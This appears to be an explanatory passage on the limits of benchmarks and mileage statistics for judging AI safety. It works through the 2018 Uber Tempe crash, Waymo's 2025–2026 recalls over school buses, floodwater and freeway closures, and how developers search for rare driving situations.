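The journal cases are also a curated sample of medicine. They are diagnostic puzzles, each with a known answer to grade against, so they leave out patients whose illness was never explained and healthy people who are merely tired. If 1,000 healthy but tired people visit a clinic and the system wrongly suspects a serious disease in 2% of them, 20 people will have needless tests. A benchmark of only ill patients would not record any of these errors. The emergency cases are closer to everyday practice, but they were also simulations.

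EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients' health. Yildirim's *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to test the system in a Boston hospital, and that its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has said any real-world use would first require clinical testing.

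## Self-driving cars and rare situations on the road

A driverless car has to respond to an unfamiliar scene within seconds, while a hospital has time to pass a difficult X-ray to a specialist. The car also can't always stop and wait, because stopping on a freeway can be dangerous.

Roads also produce many kinds of odd situations, each of them rare, and a large fleet drives far enough to encounter them. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter a situation that occurs once in a million miles about once every 80 years. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was covering about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to a notice from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Its fleet would encounter the same situation about twice a week. If there were 100 different situations of that rarity, the fleet would encounter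 nearly 30 of them a day.

### How many miles it takes to measure a rare event

Suppose every mile carries the same small probability r of a death, independently of the other miles. Then

probability of no deaths in n miles = (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a fleet averages r deaths per mile, the probability of it driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5%, the usual cut-off for "unlikely", when rn ≈ 3. If the fleet has no deaths in n miles, its operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 3/n.

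In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do better than the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, a company's cars would need to drive about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years.

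A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error on a count of k deaths is roughly 1.96/√k. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

In a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher objects that this calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Engineers take many precautions before putting a car on the road, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. As an invented example, suppose a car is either ten times as safe as the average driver or twice as dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, engineers who started out 90% sure that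 it was the safe kind can be nearly 99% sure, while those who started out 50% sure can be only 89% sure. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, and has worked on how to allow for changes in the car or its use. A new software release or a move onto freeways makes the earlier miles weaker evidence.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

A self-driving system has to perceive the people and objects around the car, predict how they will move and choose what to do. All three steps failed on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an Uber operator at the wheel. Federal investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*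 (2019).

Uber's system sorted each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It treated vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane as continuing along that lane, and "other" objects as standing still. It combined these assumptions with each object's earlier positions to predict a path. But whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and started again.

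| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
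| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the system kept losing the record of her movement that would have shown this. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for jaywalkers. The system assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still have inferred from her movement that she was crossing, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian for long enough.

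The sensors first detected her from roughly 110 metres away, which left enough room to stop. At 44 mph (about 20 metres a second), the car could stop in about 29 metres with the hardest braking its software allowed, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force.

The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. By then it could no longer steer around her or stop within its braking limit, and it held back the brakes for another second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently and unnecessarily, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

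The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, among other factors.

Pedestrians cross outside crosswalks every day, so this situation was ordinary. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. By the formula above, even 50,000 trips without a death would rule out only death rates above about one in 17,000 trips.

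### Waymo's incidents in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's taxis have no operator on board, so the software has to handle an unusual scene itself or get help from remote staff. When a problem affects the whole fleet, the company files a recall with NHTSA, even if a software update fixes it. These filings often show which of the three steps failed.

#### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around one. The car passed near students getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and went past the stop arm on the other side, according to NHTSA's letter to the company.

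In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained the fault. Its cars had recognised the buses, since they had stopped or were stopping for them. But the software also had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a release in August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a wrong prediction could cause a waiting car to drive on as if it were in the way.

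School buses are common and had not changed. Waymo traced this behaviour to the August release, so a developer's change to the car can cause a failure on a familiar input without any distribution shift.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But the incidents continued, and the NTSB is investigating several that happened in Austin in January 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it.

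Most of the incidents the regulator counted came after the fix, so the fix did not end the problem, but it may have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten months, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. The real total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing. The post also includes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

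#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this defect, which might cause a car on a faster road to slow for such water but not stop.

This was mainly a decision-making failure. Perception may have contributed, since the surface of floodwater hides its depth, but a car that detects a possible danger it can't measure has good reason to stop. Waymo's immediate response was to keep its 3,791 cars away from places and weather where they were likely to encounter flooded high-speed roads. This restriction reduces the risk but doesn't improve the cars' ability to judge floodwater.

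#### Freeway construction

Waymo's clearest recognition failures happened at roadworks. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the Bay Area cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

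These two causes call for different remedies. More pictures of cones would help a car that had not recognised a closure, but not one that had recognised it and still treated the closed lane as the safer option. Waymo's update addressed both causes by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

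The problem returned in the autumn, when Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the last three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

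California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the new incidents had come after the corrective action that followed those in May. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It also recalled all 4,488 cars in its fleet and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

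Waymo attributes the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. That description doesn't make clear whether the cars missed the closures or recognised them and went in anyway. The roadblock is even harder to classify, because a car could correctly detect every police vehicle and still not recognise that together they were a signal to stay behind.

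#### Police directing traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It had completed the update on 6 November. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. A human driver would normally assume that an officer behind a passing lorry is still there and that the last instruction still applies. If the software failed to retain the instruction, the fault resembles the lost tracking history in the Uber crash, but the published description is too short to confirm this.

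### Waymo's overall crash record

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. *Fortune* reported the figure in November 2026.

Waymo analysed its own record, and the human crash rate it used for comparison is an estimate. Waymo can log every mile and every bump, but many people never report minor crashes. The result also depends on how well the comparison adjusts for differences in roads and cities. Still, small errors could not easily explain a gap of 82%. If the estimated human rate were a third too high, Waymo's cars would still have 76% fewer injury crashes.

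The record on deaths is much less informative. At the national average, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a difference of a few deaths could be due to chance. That average also includes many rural roads, which are unlike the roads where Waymo's taxis operate.

A low average crash rate and serious weaknesses in rare situations are quite compatible, for the same reason that a benchmark average can hide poor results on unusual pictures. Suppose Waymo's crash rate is 18% of the human rate on ordinary roads but 50 times the human rate in closed lanes, which make up one mile in 100,000. The overall rate, as a share of the human one, is

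0.99999 × 18% + 0.00001 × 5,000% ≈ 18.05%

The cars would still have 82% fewer crashes even if they were extremely dangerous near road workers. The real incidents affect the figure even less, because Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. The analysis also combines miles from many software versions. The August 2025 release was in wide use for about two months before it was fixed, which is too short to change the total much.

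The average is the more relevant figure for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi. A regulator responsible for the safety of construction crews also has to consider how the cars behave around those crews.

### How developers look for rare cases

Developers start with what their own cars have recorded. At Uber, operators could tap a tablet to mark an event of interest, such as a stopped school bus, and staff regularly reviewed stretches of video. On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first school bus incident that the company later linked to the August release. Its engineers noticed in October that such incidents were increasing, found the cause, and had approval for a fix by 30 October. This is reasonable evidence that monitoring can find a recurring fault. A situation that has occurred only once is much harder to find in millions of miles of uneventful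 driving.

In 2025 Waymo also released *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset of 4,021 recorded driving segments, about 12 hours long in total. The segments show situations that each make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. A model receives the camera views and the intended route, and proposes a path for the car. Its score depends on how close that path is to ones that human raters preferred. This is fairer than comparing the path only with what the original driver did, because there may be several good ways around an obstacle such as a fallen ladder.

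The dataset tests models on scenes that an ordinary sample would almost entirely miss. But it is also curated, so it contains only scenes that the recording cars encountered and the selection process recognised as unusual. The recordings are also fixed, so they can't show how the driver behind would react if the model braked suddenly. A good score therefore doesn't establish that the model would have fewer crashes.

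#### Simulated scenes

A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene with small changes and show what would happen next. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded. This braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo ran 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. According to the NTSB, the brakes prevented a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

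Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. It therefore tested what the braking system would do once it had detected the woman, and could not show how reliably the system would detect her at night. All simulations that start from a correct list of objects have this limitation. A simulated test of perception also has to generate realistic sensor data, and even then it may leave out whatever makes the real scene confusing. The same gap affects randomised simulations used for training.

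Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is a useful check that the company had dealt with the known fault, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other rare scenes, because the engineers knew which crash it had to avoid.

The formula for deaths also applies to simulated tests. If a car handles 300 different simulated lane closures without an error, its failure rate on closures of that kind is probably below 3/300, or 1%. A fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could still mishandle up to ten of them. The 1% limit holds only if the simulated closures are a fair sample of real ones, and ordinary test sets depend on the same assumption.

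The public evidence that these methods prevent failures is mixed. Waymo validated its school bus fix before installing it, but its cars still passed stopped buses afterward. Its June update for construction zones did not prevent the incidents in October and November. Both fixes may have reduced errors considerably, but Waymo would have to publish how many buses and closures its cars met before and after each update to show that.

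### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports rarely include the number of times a car behaved correctly. By late 2025, Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses, according to an email from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office. The failure rate would be nearly one in ten if the cars had encountered 200 stopped buses, but about one in a thousand if they had encountered 20,000. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses, but the recall filing doesn't include a figure.

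The number of known incidents also depends on who sees them. NHTSA's school bus inquiry began with media reports. People may be more likely to film a driverless taxi's mistakes than a human driver's because the taxi stands out, while only the company may know about an error on an empty road at night. The size of a recall is also a poor guide to how common a fault is. Waymo's freeway recall followed 11 closed-lane incidents but covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, because the cars run related software.

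The accounts of these failures come mostly from Waymo, which has the recordings. They are detailed enough to distinguish the car that detected floodwater and drove on from the cars that missed ramp-closure signs. But the recall filings do not describe the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether distribution shift caused even the clearest of these recognition failures, the missed signs in Phoenix. The training data may have lacked signs of that kind, or the software may have missed them even though they were well represented.
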